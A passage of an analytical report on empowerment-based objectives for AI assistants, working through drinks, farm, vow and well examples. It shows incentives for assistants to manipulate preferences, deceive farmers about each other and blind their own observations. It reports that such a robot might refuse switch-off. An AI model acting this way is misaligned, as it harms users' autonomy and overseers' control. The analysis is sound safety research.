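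Such goals are ordinary. Marrying, training for a profession, signing a mortgage and publishing a book under one's own name all rule out things that were possible before, and people often value them partly for that reason. A measure of how much someone could still bring about counts the alternatives they lost but doesn't count the value of the one they chose. Designers can reduce the conflict by giving empowerment a small weight alongside a task reward, as Du and colleagues did. This weakens the incentive relative to the rest of the score but doesn't change its direction.

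### Blocking a choice and talking someone out of it

In Du and colleagues' lander simulation, the assistant blocks the pilot from landing, but the pilot still wants to land. The assistant had no way to change where the pilot wanted to go, since the game set the landing site and the assistant could act only on the thrusters. The hovering is therefore evidence of a conflict between empowerment and people's goals, but not of preference tampering. Whether an assistant blocks or persuades will depend on what it can do and how each method affects its score.

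Comparing blocking with persuasion requires adding a first period to the settling example, in which the person decides whether to settle. Suppose having that choice is worth 1 bit in the first period, and the later totals of 10 or 30 bits are discounted once, by a factor of 0.9. An assistant that blocks the choice, for example by letting the farm go to another buyer, removes the 1 bit. An assistant that persuades the person keeps it, because capacity counts an option whether or not anyone will take it.

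| What the assistant does | Chance of settling | First period | Later periods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 1 | 12.6 | 13.6 |
| Persuades with partial success | 20% | 1 | 23.4 | 24.4 |
| Blocks the choice | 0% | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| Persuades completely | 0% | 1 | 27 | 28 |

(The figures are in bits and were calculated for this report.)

Blocking lowers the assistant's score by 1 bit, and this penalty is the protection that empowerment is supposed to give. In this example the penalty is far too small to deter the assistant, which loses 1 bit now but gains 2 extra bits in every later period. Persuasion carries no penalty. It scores higher than blocking once the assistant can bring the chance of settling below about 5.6 percent, and the assistant scores highest when the user is free to settle but no longer wants to at all.

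This matters for oversight because someone whose way is blocked still wants the farm and is likely to complain, while someone who has been talked out of it may be sincerely grateful, like Alice with her fast food. If a designer responds to complaints by heavily penalizing any action that removes an option, the penalty discourages blocking but leaves the incentive to persuade unchanged (this report's inference).

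An assistant can also delay a choice. Heitzig and Potham find in the 2026 paper that a robot using their measure of power will sometimes ask for confirmation before it carries out an order. The order may be a mistake, and if it is irreversible, waiting keeps the person's choice open for longer. The robot eventually obeys, because a goal that it never carried out would not count as attainable. If the person makes a mistake 10 percent of the time and the discount factor on reaching goals is 0.99, the best policy is to ask for confirmation once. By their formula, this raises the discounted chance of getting the intended result from 0.89 to 0.96, and a second confirmation lowers it slightly (own arithmetic). So a robot using a measure based on attaining goals has a reason to let the lander land, which it would not have under a measure of bare capacity. But the result is for a robot that ignores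 all later periods. A robot that also counted the person's power afterward would have a further reason to stall whenever the order closed off options (our inference).

Such a robot's score does depend on what people will probably do. Heitzig and Potham expect, without a formal analysis, that a robot concerned with someone's future power would give them the means to harm themselves only if it thought they would most probably not use them. With a person at risk, the robot could either withhold the means or make the person less inclined to self-harm and then provide the means, which would preserve the person's present options as well as their future (this report's extension). Most people would welcome the second kind of influence if the robot used honest methods, but the incentive behind it has the same structure as the incentive to talk someone out of wanting a farm or a child.

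### When the escape does hold

Maximizing empowerment avoids the incentive to change what people want when the assistant makes only one decision. If the robot with the doors acts once and is scored on the person's capacity at that moment, nothing the person does afterward can affect the score. The robot therefore gains by opening B and C, and gains nothing from persuasion.

One-shot scoring can still cover a long horizon. In the settling example, the assistant could be scored once, at the start, on everything the person could bring about over the decision and the next three periods. Settling leads to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories and staying free leads to 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, so the capacity is log₂ 520, or 9.02 bits. Blocking the choice to settle lowers this to log₂ 512, or exactly 9 bits. Persuasion leaves it at 9.02, because the person could still settle. Neither method raises the score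 (own calculation). The incentive in the earlier version came from scoring the person again after they had moved, not from the length of the horizon.

A designer might therefore make the assistant keep using its starting calculation for as long as it operates. But such an assistant would have little reason to help someone who had settled. Doubling the outcomes the person can reach in each period, from 2 to 4, would double their empowerment on the farm, but it would raise the number of possible histories only from 520 to 576 and the score by only 0.15 bits. Setting the discount factor to 0 is not an equivalent solution, because if the assistant receives its reward after the person has moved, the person's wants have already influenced even the first reward.

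The assistant also has no incentive to change what the person wants over time if the person's path doesn't depend on their wants, or if every path they might want leads to situations with the same capacity. The coffee drinker meets the second condition. Tea today and coffee today lead to the same choice tomorrow, so the capacity is 0.81 bits every morning, or about 8.1 bits in total at a discount factor of 0.9, whatever the person comes to prefer. Many small everyday tastes are probably like this, and a capacity-based assistant would have no reason to interfere with them. Decisions about work, family and where to live mostly do affect which choices the person has later.

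Finally, a designer can keep people's actual wants out of the assistant's predictions. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) does this by having the robot predict people's behaviour as an average over all the goals they might have. If the possible goals favour settling and staying free equally, the robot always expects a 50 percent chance of settling and a total of 20 bits (this report's application of the method, with the same bits per period). Talking this particular person out of the farm would change their life but not the robot's forecast, so a robot that plans with this forecast has no incentive to do it.

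The protection comes from leaving the person's actual wants out of the model, and it can fail. The 2025 model also includes habits and social norms, which can differ from one state to another. We infer that the robot's forecast rises if it can bring about a state in which it expects people to settle less often. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham also suggest a middle course, in which the robot would learn which goals a person is likely to have and weight them accordingly. That would make it more useful to someone who wants a farm, but it would also let the person's wants affect the robot's score again. If an assistant is trained by trial and error on real people, their wants affect its score from the start, because its rewards come from the situations they actually choose.

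## Empowerment measured on how people actually behave

Myers, Ellis and colleagues proposed effective empowerment for assistants in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. This measure uses people's actual behaviour, which reflects their wants, so the score can depend on a person's wants even when the assistant makes only one decision. Premise (3) therefore fails earlier for this measure than for capacity-based empowerment.

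### Replacing the best case with the actual case

Myers and colleagues define the score for one situation as

(1) I(aᴴ; s⁺ | s) = the average of log₂ [P(s⁺ | s, aᴴ) / P(s⁺ | s)],

where aᴴ is the person's action in situation *s*, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. Each extra step of delay is γ times as likely as the one before, so with γ = 0.9 the later state is about ten steps away on average. The assistant's objective adds up these scores over time:

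(2) E(πᴴ, πᴿ) = the expected sum over times *t* of γᵗ × I(aₜᴴ; s⁺ | sₜ).

Here πᴴ is the person's policy and πᴿ is the assistant's. Equation (1) is the mutual information from the lamp example, without the maximum over action distributions that defines capacity. The person's policy therefore affects which situations arise, how often each action occurs, and what happens between the action and s⁺. Wants affected the capacity-based assistant's total score only through which situations arose.

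Myers and colleagues dropped the maximum partly for convenience, since an assistant can observe what a person does but not what they would do under a more powerful policy. They also wanted the assistant to help people reach the states they want, rather than all possible states.

In the robot example with four goals and seven irrelevant switches, capacity is higher under the policy that blocks every goal and leaves the switches working. Effective empowerment takes the person's behaviour into account, so it can be higher under the policy that lets the person reach their goal. If the four goals are equally likely, the robot can't tell which one the person has, and the person never touches the switches, effective empowerment is 0 bits under the blocking policy and 2 bits under the helpful one (own calculation).

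### Learning the score from experience

The probabilities in equation (1) are hard to calculate directly, so the assistant learns them with three neural networks. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers:

- φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) represents the current state together with the assistant's and the person's actions.
- φ′(s, aᴿ) represents the same moment without the person's action.
- ψ(g) represents a possible future state *g*.

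Training uses a *contrastive loss*, which works like a matching exercise. From a batch of recorded moments and the future states that followed them, the networks learn to pick out which future belongs to which moment, and the reverse. They do this by making the inner product of each true pair large compared with those of mismatched pairs. (An inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) After ideal training, the inner products satisfy

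φ · ψ(g) = log [P(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / (C₁ P(g))]

φ′ · ψ(g) = log [P(g | s, aᴿ) / (C₂ P(g))],

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Subtracting the second from the first cancels P(g), the overall probability of the future state. This leaves the log ratio in equation (1), plus a constant. The assistant's reward is therefore

r = (φ − φ′) · ψ(g).

The reward is high when knowing the person's action makes the actual future much easier to predict. The algorithm repeatedly collects experience with the person, updates the three networks, and uses reinforcement learning to improve the assistant's policy.

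Suppose someone chooses at random each morning whether to ask for tea or coffee, with equal probability, and today asks for coffee and gets it. Half of all coffee requests succeed, but coffee arrives on only a quarter of all mornings, so the log ratio is log₂(0.5 / 0.25), or 1 bit. If the person always asks for coffee, it arrives on half of all mornings, and the log ratio is log₂(0.5 / 0.5), or 0. The request and the drink are the same in both cases, but the assistant earns a reward only when it could not have predicted the request (own calculation).

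Myers and colleagues state that C₁ and C₂ don't affect which policy is best. But for a similar estimator, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) state in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* that these terms can vary with the state and the action, and disappear only with perfect training and an unlimited number of comparisons. An assistant might therefore also gain by steering people into situations where the estimate is too high (this report's inference).

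### A settled person scores zero

In the full drinks example, the outcome is that morning's drink. As before, requests for tea succeed 9 times in 10, requests for coffee succeed 5 times in 10, and a failed request leaves the person with nothing. The table gives effective empowerment in bits per morning (own calculation).

| How often the person asks for tea | Machine as it is | Machine repaired |
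|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| 1 morning in 10 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Half of all mornings, unpredictably | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |

The capacity is 0.81 bits in every row, or 0.90 after the repair, but anyone who always asks for the same drink has an effective empowerment of 0.

An assistant that talks a settled coffee drinker into wavering evenly between coffee and tea gains 0.80 bits per morning, or about 8 bits in total with a discount factor of 0.9. It gains nothing by repairing the coffee machine, which is what this person would want. It would also gain nothing by turning the person into a settled tea drinker, which is how the assistant scored on current wants gained. Both assistants gain by tampering with the person's preferences.

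If the assistant speaks before the person orders, it can gain the 0.80 bits that same morning, so it has an incentive to speak even if it doesn't look far ahead. The capacity-based assistant had no such incentive when it made a single decision.

The wavering also has to be unpredictable. Someone who strictly alternates between tea and coffee scores 0 if the state includes yesterday's order, because that order determines today's. As with the dead switch, variety counts only if different actions have different effects.

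Ellis and colleagues confirm that predictability lowers the score. They point out that effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the person's next action, a measure of how hard that action is to predict. A programmer writing boilerplate, the routine code that most programs need, therefore has little empowerment. The researchers' assistant writes the boilerplate and leaves the programmer the parts that are harder to predict.

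This response to predictability is more benign than making someone waver. The training method also makes tampering unlikely, because the assistant learns to complete existing text and is never rewarded for changing what a programmer does next. The incentive therefore remains hidden, in the sense used earlier (this report's inference). An assistant that learns by trial and error while interacting with a person lacks this protection.

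Song and colleagues measured the effective empowerment of AI agents over their own surroundings, and their results show how much the measure depends on behaviour. In the same small grid world, agents scored 0.19 bits when instructed to reason before acting and 0.01 bits without that instruction. In most of their tests, higher scores went with better performance. But in a simulated retail service where all the models nearly always failed, the smaller models scored higher because they invented varied invalid commands and received varied error messages. These agents were not people, and nobody was trying to make them erratic, but the result shows that aimless variety can raise the measured score.

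### The picture of reachable futures

Myers and colleagues also give a geometric description of the measure that makes it seem closer to capacity than it is. Each action gives a probability distribution over future states, and the person's behaviour determines the average of these distributions. They state that the mutual information equals the distance from this average to the furthest distribution the person could achieve. More empowerment would then mean a larger set of reachable futures, whether or not the person uses them.

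For an arbitrary way of behaving, however, mutual information equals the *average* distance, weighted by how often the person takes each action. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this average and connects the maximum distance to maximized mutual information. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) uses the same average in the special case where all goals are equally likely.

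The two formulas agree when the distribution of actions achieves the capacity, which in the drinks example means asking for tea about 47 percent of the time, but they can differ widely otherwise. For someone who asks for tea one morning in ten, the average distance is 0.40 bits and the maximum is 2.77. For someone who always asks for coffee, the average is 0 and the maximum is infinite, because their usual behaviour never results in tea (own calculation). The picture of a growing set of possibilities therefore describes capacity-based empowerment but not Equation (1), which gives no weight to a possibility that the person never chooses.

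### When the variety comes from different people

The best reply to the wavering example is that the assistant doesn't see anyone's goal, so people's behaviour can be unpredictable to it even when nobody is undecided. When Myers and colleagues relate empowerment to reward, they assume a distribution of possible reward functions, which they suggest could represent uncertainty about one person's objective, a set of skills the person might attempt, or a population of people with different objectives.

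Suppose half of an assistant's users always want tea and the other half always want coffee, and the assistant can't tell which it is serving. Equation (1) gives 0.80 bits, the same as for one wavering person. Switching one user in a hundred from coffee to tea changes the score by only about 0.001 bits, while repairing the machine adds 0.10 bits. The assistant now has a much stronger incentive to repair the machine than to change anyone's taste (own calculation).

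But an incentive to change what people want remains if most of them want the same thing. If 90 percent of the users want coffee, the score is 0.40 bits. Repairing the machine adds only 0.02, whereas converting enough coffee drinkers to split the population evenly adds 0.40. An assistant that could persuade people on this scale would gain by making their tastes more varied. Many people would prefer this to an assistant that makes everyone want the same thing, but the assistant would still be changing people's wants to raise its score.

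The reply also weakens as the assistant gets to know its users. In their formal analysis, Myers and colleagues condition the score on the full history of states and of the person's past actions, so a settled user's first order is enough to predict all their later ones. With equal numbers of tea and coffee drinkers, the assistant's expected score is 0.80 bits on the first morning and 0 on every later one. If it made each user waver, its expected total would be about 8 bits at a discount factor of 0.9. The incentive to unsettle individuals therefore returns after one morning (own calculation).

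A designer could keep past orders out of the state, but this can create the opposite incentive when the score is based on a later outcome. Suppose the outcome is the drink that a user gets several mornings later. If users have fixed tastes, the score is 0.80 bits, because the same person will probably make the same request again. This is true even if nobody carries out today's order, because mutual information measures how well an action predicts an outcome, whether or not the action causes it. If each user chooses afresh every morning, today's order doesn't help predict the later drink, and the score is 0. The assistant would then gain by keeping people fixed in their different tastes, a form of the lock-in that arises from scoring on initial wants (this report's inference).

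Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might do so to raise its reward. In the drinks example, an assistant that stopped keeping track of which user it was serving could raise its score from 0 to 0.80 bits per morning without changing anything for the users.

### The graph test

The formula for the learned reward takes the person's action as an input. This gives the causal influence diagram a path that the capacity-based score lacked:

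assistant's action → what the person wants → what the person does → score

By Everitt and colleagues' criterion, the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on the person's wants. With the numbers in the drinks example, changing those wants raises the score.

The person's behaviour affects the reward by two other paths. First, their later behaviour helps bring about the future state *g*, on which the reward depends. Making the assistant greedy, so that it maximizes only the current reward, doesn't remove this path, because the current reward already depends on a later state. Second, their behaviour supplies the data that trains φ, φ′ and ψ, so an assistant that changes how someone behaves also changes how the networks calculate future rewards.

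One detail of the algorithm can prevent the assistant from being rewarded when a person simply obeys its suggestions. Suppose the assistant suggests tea or coffee at random each morning and the person always obeys. Equation (1) still gives 0.80 bits, although the assistant is making the choice. The implemented reward gives 0, because φ′ includes the assistant's action and can therefore predict the person's request (own calculation). Myers and colleagues say their theory doesn't require this input. They included it because it made learning easier, which they suggest is due to reduced noise. It only helps when the suggestion is part of the network's input. If the assistant made its suggestion a step earlier and the state kept no record of it, the obedient person would again appear to be in control.

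Like the recommenders, an assistant could exploit these paths without estimating what anyone wants. Premise (3) is therefore false for effective empowerment, both in a single decision and over time.

### What the theorem guarantees

Myers and colleagues prove a result that might seem to answer this objection. Their theorem relates effective empowerment to how well people achieve what they want:

√E ≤ (β / e) × J,

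where E is effective empowerment, J is the average reward that people obtain, and *e* is about 2.72. The average covers the whole distribution of reward functions that people might have. J lies between 0 and 1, and β measures how consistently people choose better actions. Suppose β is 2 and E is 0.09 in natural-logarithm units, or about 0.13 bits. Then J must be at least 0.3 × 2.72 / 2, or about 0.41 (own arithmetic). High empowerment thus guarantees a certain average reward, while low empowerment guarantees nothing and doesn't show that people are doing badly.

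The theorem applies when γ is close enough to 1 and three assumptions hold. Song and colleagues list these assumptions when they adapt the theorem to AI agents.

The argument assumes that every way of dividing a fixed amount of value among the possible states is equally likely, which makes strong, narrow wants rare. With ten states, only about 2 percent of reward functions place more than half of the value on a single state (own calculation). Myers and colleagues say the argument can work for other reward distributions, but would generally need a correction that favours states people are more likely to want. To apply that correction, a designer would have to estimate how common different wants are, which brings back some of the preference inference the method was meant to avoid (this report's inference).

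*Every state is reachable.* The person can eventually get from any state to any other. This excludes irreversible choices, such as permanently settling on the farm in the previous section's example.

*People are noisily rational.* The probability that a person takes an action is proportional to exp(β Q), where Q is the total reward they can expect after taking it. With β = 0 they choose at random, and with a large β they nearly always choose the best action. More consistent choices can lower a single person's effective empowerment. For someone who values coffee at 1 and tea at 0, it is 0.80 bits at β = 0, 0.45 at β = 4 and 0.05 at β = 10 (own calculation). The theorem avoids this problem by averaging over people, or occasions, with different wants.

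The proof shows why differences in what people want matter so much. When γ is close to 1, the later state s⁺ is so far in the future that the current action has almost no effect on it. The action can still help predict s⁺ by revealing the person's reward function, which will continue to guide their behaviour. Myers and colleagues therefore bound the information that actions give about the future by the information they give about the reward function. They then bound that information about the reward function by how much better the person does than someone acting at random.

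The information that actions give about a reward function can't exceed the initial uncertainty about it. If everyone wants the same thing, that information is 0. If people are split between two wants, it is at most 0.47 bits for a nine-to-one split and 1 bit for an even one (own calculation). An assistant that could change what people want could therefore raise its maximum long-horizon score by making their wants more varied.

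The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it takes the distribution of wants as given. If an assistant replaces one distribution with another, the inequality can hold for the new one, but J then measures how well people satisfy their new wants. Alice, sincerely satisfied with her fast food, would therefore count as a success. J doesn't measure whether people are better off by their original wants, or whether they would have agreed to the change.

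## Whether the person's mind counts as part of the world being controlled

Both empowerment formulas measure how far a person's actions determine a later state of the world, but neither defines the state or the person. A designer has to choose which outcomes count and decide what is part of the person and what is part of the world. If the outcomes are the contents of Alice's kitchen, a change in her tastes isn't one of them, but if they include her state of mind, her control over her tastes counts toward her empowerment.

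### Where the person ends

Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) proposes human empowerment as the main goal for advanced AI, and describes several bad ways to draw these lines. If the outcomes are whatever the person perceives, a mirror gives them a lot of empowerment, because every movement they make changes what they see. In a world made only of text, a command that repeats whatever the person types would bring their empowerment close to its maximum. Cannell proposes counting states of the world instead of perceptions.

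The boundary between the person and the world causes more trouble. Cannell points out that the usual formula treats the agent as a black box outside the world, able to send out any sequence of signals. But a real mind is a physical object that others can damage or disconnect, and its capacity to reason is limited. For example, typing a certain sequence of characters into a computer today would give the typist control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. If every possible sequence counts, the formula credits anyone who has a keyboard with that control, though in practice nobody can work out what to type. Cannell calls these problems "Cartesian objections". He suggests counting only the states that an agent could realistically reach, and basing its options on a realistic model of how it thinks.

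With that repair, the score depends on the person's mind even if every outcome lies outside it (this report's inference), because someone's realistic options depend on their knowledge, habits and self-control. An assistant can influence all of these.

### Leaving the mind out

Suppose the designer counts only outcomes outside the person and scores the assistant once, so the person's later choices can't affect the score. The assistant then has no incentive to change what the person wants, but it has no incentive to preserve what they want either. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between lacking an incentive to change something and having an incentive to preserve it.

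An assistant that is indifferent to people's wants can do a lot of damage to them. In an example made up for this report, a person with a bad back can take one of two painkillers. The first lets them walk to any of 100 places, while the second lets them walk to any of 101 but gradually makes them stop caring about their friends. Capacity-based empowerment is log₂ 100 with the first drug and log₂ 101 with the second, so the assistant gains 0.014 bits by choosing the second. The score gives no weight to the loss of affection, so any gain in the outcomes it counts outweighs that loss.

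An incentive to preserve people's wants would prevent the assistant from changing them, but it would bring back the problem of lock-in. Leaving the person's mind out of the outcomes stops wants from affecting the empowerment score directly, but they can still affect it through what the person does.

A designer may also include the mind without meaning to. An assistant that talks with people has a record of what they say. If their later words count as outcomes, so do the opinions and moods those words express (this report's inference).

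### Counting the mind

Including mental states among the outcomes gives some protection. Suppose an assistant fixed someone's wants so firmly that nothing the person did, read or thought could alter them. The person's actions would no longer influence that part of the state, and the assistant's score would lose whatever that influence had added. The score would also fall if the person's wants began to change at random, or if somebody else controlled them.

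However, the score is highest for a mind that its owner can change at will. Someone who could choose each morning among eight ambitions would have 3 bits of control over their ambition, while someone with a lifelong ambition they couldn't change would have none. A parent who could decide to stop loving their child would score higher than one who couldn't. An assistant scored this way gains by making people's deepest attachments optional, even if people never use the option (this report's inference).

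### A vow and an addiction

Whether this is good for someone depends on the attachment. Suppose one person has made a firm vow never to drink alcohol, and another is addicted to it and longs to stop. Each has to decide every evening whether to drink. The vow and the craving are equally strong, in that each person succeeds 1 time in 10 when they try to act against theirs or get rid of it. An assistant could raise this to 9 times in 10.

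The designer can treat the vow or the craving in three ways: as part of the person who decides, as an obstacle in the world between the decision and the action, or as one of the outcomes, alongside whether the person drinks. The table gives the capacity for each choice, and the figures are the same for the vow and the addiction (own calculation; the last row assumes that the person controls the drink and the state of mind separately).

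| Where the designer places the vow or craving | Before | After the assistant loosens it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the person | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Between decision and action | 0.05 bits | 0.76 bits | 0.71 |
| Among the outcomes | 1.05 bits | 1.76 bits | 0.71 |

If the designer places the addiction and the vow inside the person, the assistant gains nothing by weakening the vow. It also gains nothing by curing the addiction, because the formula assumes that an addicted person is as free to refuse a drink as anyone else. With either of the other placements, the assistant gains 0.71 bits by curing the addiction or by weakening the vow.

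To get the right answer in both cases, the designer would have to count the vow as part of the person and the craving as part of the outside world. The person with the vow wants to keep that state of mind, while the person with the craving wants to lose it. An assistant that never estimates what people want can't make this distinction (this report's inference). A designer could provide a list of recognized addictions, but this would not help with less clear cases, such as devotion to a demanding religion or job.

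### Cannell's argument that changes would serve us

Cannell has a reason to be less worried about this. His argument starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that nearly all long-term goals require the same intermediate ones, such as health, wealth and knowledge. A selfish AI would pursue these for itself, and an altruistic one would pursue them for people. He concludes that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values.

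In a comment under the essay, Cannell states the claim formally. Let P(wₜ) be a person's power in the world state at time *t*, and V(wₜ) how much they value that state. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the plan that maximizes the sum of γᵗ P(wₜ) becomes roughly the same as the plan that maximizes the sum of γᵗ V(wₜ), for a wide range of possible value functions V. He attributes this to existing convergence theorems and does not derive it.

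Cannell also asks whether such an AI would try to change people's brains or values, for example by making them less interested in socializing, sex or games. He answers "Yes and no". He says that using clever words to influence people toward greater future empowerment looks like "fairly low hanging fruit". Later, if human minds became the main limit on human empowerment, the AI would try to alter them too. But because of convergence, he expects such changes to be in people's long-term interest. He thinks the AI would usually find it easier to do the hard work itself, at least until people can upload their minds to computers.

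Cannell's other safeguard is identity. To calculate someone's future empowerment, the AI has to locate that person in the futures it predicts. He argues that this already requires the person to go on existing as the same person.

In the comments on the essay, several readers objected that people want power in order to use it. One argued that whether someone began as an ordinary person, a sadist or a paperclip maximizer, the AI would prefer them to end up wanting only to be powerful. Cannell replied that the AI has no incentive to change a person's long-term values, but he conceded that it may have an incentive to change their discount rate to match its own. This is a large concession, because a person's discount rate affects whether they take a year off to travel or give up a career to look after a dying parent (this report's inference).

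The same reader answered the point about identity by arguing that an AI that maximizes empowerment would treat identity only as a constraint on its search. The AI would still look for the most powerful future being that passed whatever test it used for being the same person.

Another reader compared two ways for an AI to spend a Monday. It could accumulate resources and hand them over on Tuesday, or it could brainwash the person into being power-hungry, so that from Tuesday they acquired more resources themselves. The reader could not see how the formula would favour the first. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than humans would generate wealth more effectively by itself. But the AI could do both, and however much it earns, the person can still spend some of it. If it earns someone $1,000 a day and they spend $200, persuading them to spend nothing raises their daily savings by a quarter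 (own example).

The convergence claim has the same gap. A plan to maximize someone's power and a plan to satisfy their values may both begin with years of saving, but only the second ends with the person spending the money on something they care about. Cannell accepts that an AI devoted purely to empowerment would always prefer long-term options to short-term enjoyment. He therefore suggests learning people's short-term values directly, which explains the "almost" in his title. Doing so would bring back reward inference, and with it the incentive to replace short-term wants with ones that are easier to satisfy (this report's inference).

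Another commenter asked how the AI would respond if, after 500 years of a full life, she decided to die. Cannell said that an AI devoted solely to her empowerment would never want her to give up. He defended this outcome with the case of a happy man who becomes suicidal because of a brain tumour caused by a cosmic ray. Before the accident, the man would have wanted an AI to prevent it, and afterward he would probably accept a cure. That is a persuasive reason to treat the man, but it appeals to what he wanted before and would want if he were well, not to his empowerment (this report's observation).

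### The exchange with Byrnes

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, criticized Cannell's argument. Byrnes doubts that anyone can define manipulation precisely enough to build the definition into an AI. Cannell's essay had set aside the Cartesian objections, arguing that any powerful AI would have to overcome them anyway. Byrnes takes this to mean that an AI would learn what it means to avoid being manipulated itself, and would then somehow apply the same idea to people.

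He doesn't think the idea would carry over. An AI that wants paperclips will avoid being talked out of wanting them because there would then be fewer paperclips. People, by contrast, don't fully know what they want in the long run and are still finding out. When they object to manipulation, they express a preference about how that process should go, and the paperclip AI has no such process to protect.

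Cannell replied in a comment under Byrnes's post that the Cartesian objections were only about the mathematical definition of empowerment. This matches the essay, which discusses mirrors, severed connections and sequences of signals that nobody could work out under Cartesian objections, and changes to people's values under a separate heading. But he also concedes that empowerment "is not the absence of being manipulated", and that an AI that maximizes it could find that manipulating people is the best way to increase their long-term potential. He adds that every approach to alignment has to deal with this tradeoff, and that parents face it with their children.

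Cannell's reply contradicts the argument's conclusion that an empowerment assistant has no incentive to change what people want. Every approach may face the tradeoff, and if so, manipulation is no special reason to reject empowerment.

### Power as the ability to reach possible goals

Heitzig and Potham designed their measure of human power partly to avoid estimating people's actual wants, which they regard as changeable and impossible to identify with certainty. In the 2025 version, a person's power in situation *s* is

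W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum covers every goal *g* that the person might have. A goal is an event, such as getting a cup of coffee, and V(s, g) is the probability that the person would bring it about if it were their goal. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes still gives 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, which between them have four possible outcomes, gives log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

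In the drinks example, a person can get tea with probability 0.9 and coffee with probability 0.5. Heitzig and Potham require every course of events to fulfil some possible goal, so having no drink also counts as a goal. The person's best way to achieve it is to order coffee, because the machine fails half the time. With ζ = 2, the person's power is log₂ (0.81 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 0.39 bits. Repairing the coffee machine raises it to log₂ (0.81 + 0.81 + 0.01), or 0.70 bits (own calculation).

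These figures are the same for someone who always wants coffee, someone who always wants tea and someone who can't decide. The formula treats all the goals equally and doesn't depend on which one the person has. A robot scored on this situation alone therefore gains nothing by making the coffee drinker prefer tea or become undecided. It does gain by repairing the machine, which an assistant scored on effective empowerment had no reason to do for a settled coffee drinker.

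The boundary problem remains because someone has to choose the list of possible goals. If the list includes states of mind, such as no longer caring about a vow, a person's power again rises when those states become easier for them to reach (this report's inference).

To calculate V(s, g), the robot needs a model of how the person would behave if they had each goal. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the person acts from habit a fraction ν of the time. Otherwise they are noisily rational. They estimate how well each action serves the goal, based on what they expect other people to do and what they believe about the robot, and β again measures how consistently they choose better actions. V(s, g) is the robot's own estimate of how often this behaviour would succeed.

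The formula depends on β, ν, and the person's habits and expectations, but not on their actual goals. If the robot can change any of the things the formula depends on, it may gain by doing so.

### What a robot can still gain by changing a mind

β represents a person's *decision skill*. Suppose each of four buttons achieves a different goal, and ζ = 2. At β = 2, a person presses the right button 71 percent of the time and has 1.02 bits of power. At β = 4, they press it 95 percent of the time and have 1.85 bits (own calculation). Heitzig and Potham note that when β varies with the situation, the robot has an incentive to create situations where β is higher. They expect the robot to teach people useful skills and give them useful information.

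The robot also has a reason to limit the number of choices it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have more options. The best number of options under Heitzig and Potham's formula is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1), which is about 6 for β = 2 and ζ = 2. An assistant that maximized capacity would offer as many options as it could.

In the model, second thoughts look the same as mistakes. Someone who hesitates over taking a job because part of them doesn't want it looks the same as someone who is bad at pursuing jobs. The robot would gain by making either of them more decisive (this report's inference).

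*Habits* bring back the problem of the vow and the addiction. If the robot's model treats the vow as a habit that operates 9 times in 10 whatever the person's goal, the person always succeeds when the goal is to abstain, but only 1 time in 10 when the goal is to drink. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂ (1 + 0.01), or 0.01 bits. If the robot weakens the habit until it operates only 1 time in 10, their power rises to 0.86 bits. The figures for the addicted person are the same, with drinking and abstaining swapped (own calculation).

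Unlike capacity, this measure can rise when a person gains willpower. Suppose someone wants to stay sober for a year but has a 1 in 100 chance of slipping each day. Their chance of success is under 3 percent. Resolve that worked only while they had this goal could raise that chance to nearly 100 percent without making any other goal harder to reach, so their power would rise (own calculation). But people often make vows to bind themselves for times when they will want something else. A vow that works at those times makes other goals harder to reach, so the robot would gain by weakening it.

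*Norms* affect people's habits and what they expect of one another. Heitzig and Potham predict that the robot will generally follow norms that help people achieve their goals, such as conventions for passing each other in the street. By the same reasoning, a robot that could change norms would have an incentive to weaken those that prevent more goals than they help people achieve, which might include a shared day of rest (this report's inference).

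The model protects people's *beliefs about the robot* better. It assumes that the person expects the worst from any action the robot has not publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for its realism. A robot can increase someone's power by making a binding commitment, such as labelling its buttons and then acting as labelled. In the model, it can't do so by charming people into trusting it, because unearned trust doesn't affect how they behave. As with the sum over possible goals, the robot gains nothing by changing something its score leaves out (this report's inference).

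Heitzig and Potham report a clear incentive to manipulate people's *beliefs about each other*. The robot might give people false expectations of how others will behave if accurate ones would make their goals harder to reach. Suppose two farmers share a well that runs dry every summer because both take too much water. Each would take less if he thought the other would report him, but neither would actually report the other. A robot that convinces each farmer that the other would report him keeps the well from running dry, and both can then reach more of their goals (own example).

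Heitzig and Potham say their objective would probably also lead the robot to manipulate people's beliefs strategically and sometimes refuse to let people switch it off. They say it isn't clear whether these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase the total power of the people involved. The farmers might accept the lie once they saw the full well, or they might resent it. The measure can't be used to predict which, because it doesn't include what either of them wants.

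Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot for any gap between what people expect of each other and what the robot predicts they will do. This would discourage the lie about the neighbours. However, the robot could also close the gap by persuading each farmer to become the informer the other expects (this report's inference). The penalty applies only to beliefs about other people's behaviour, so the robot's incentives to change habits, norms and decisiveness would remain.

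## What the experiments with empowerment assistants have tested

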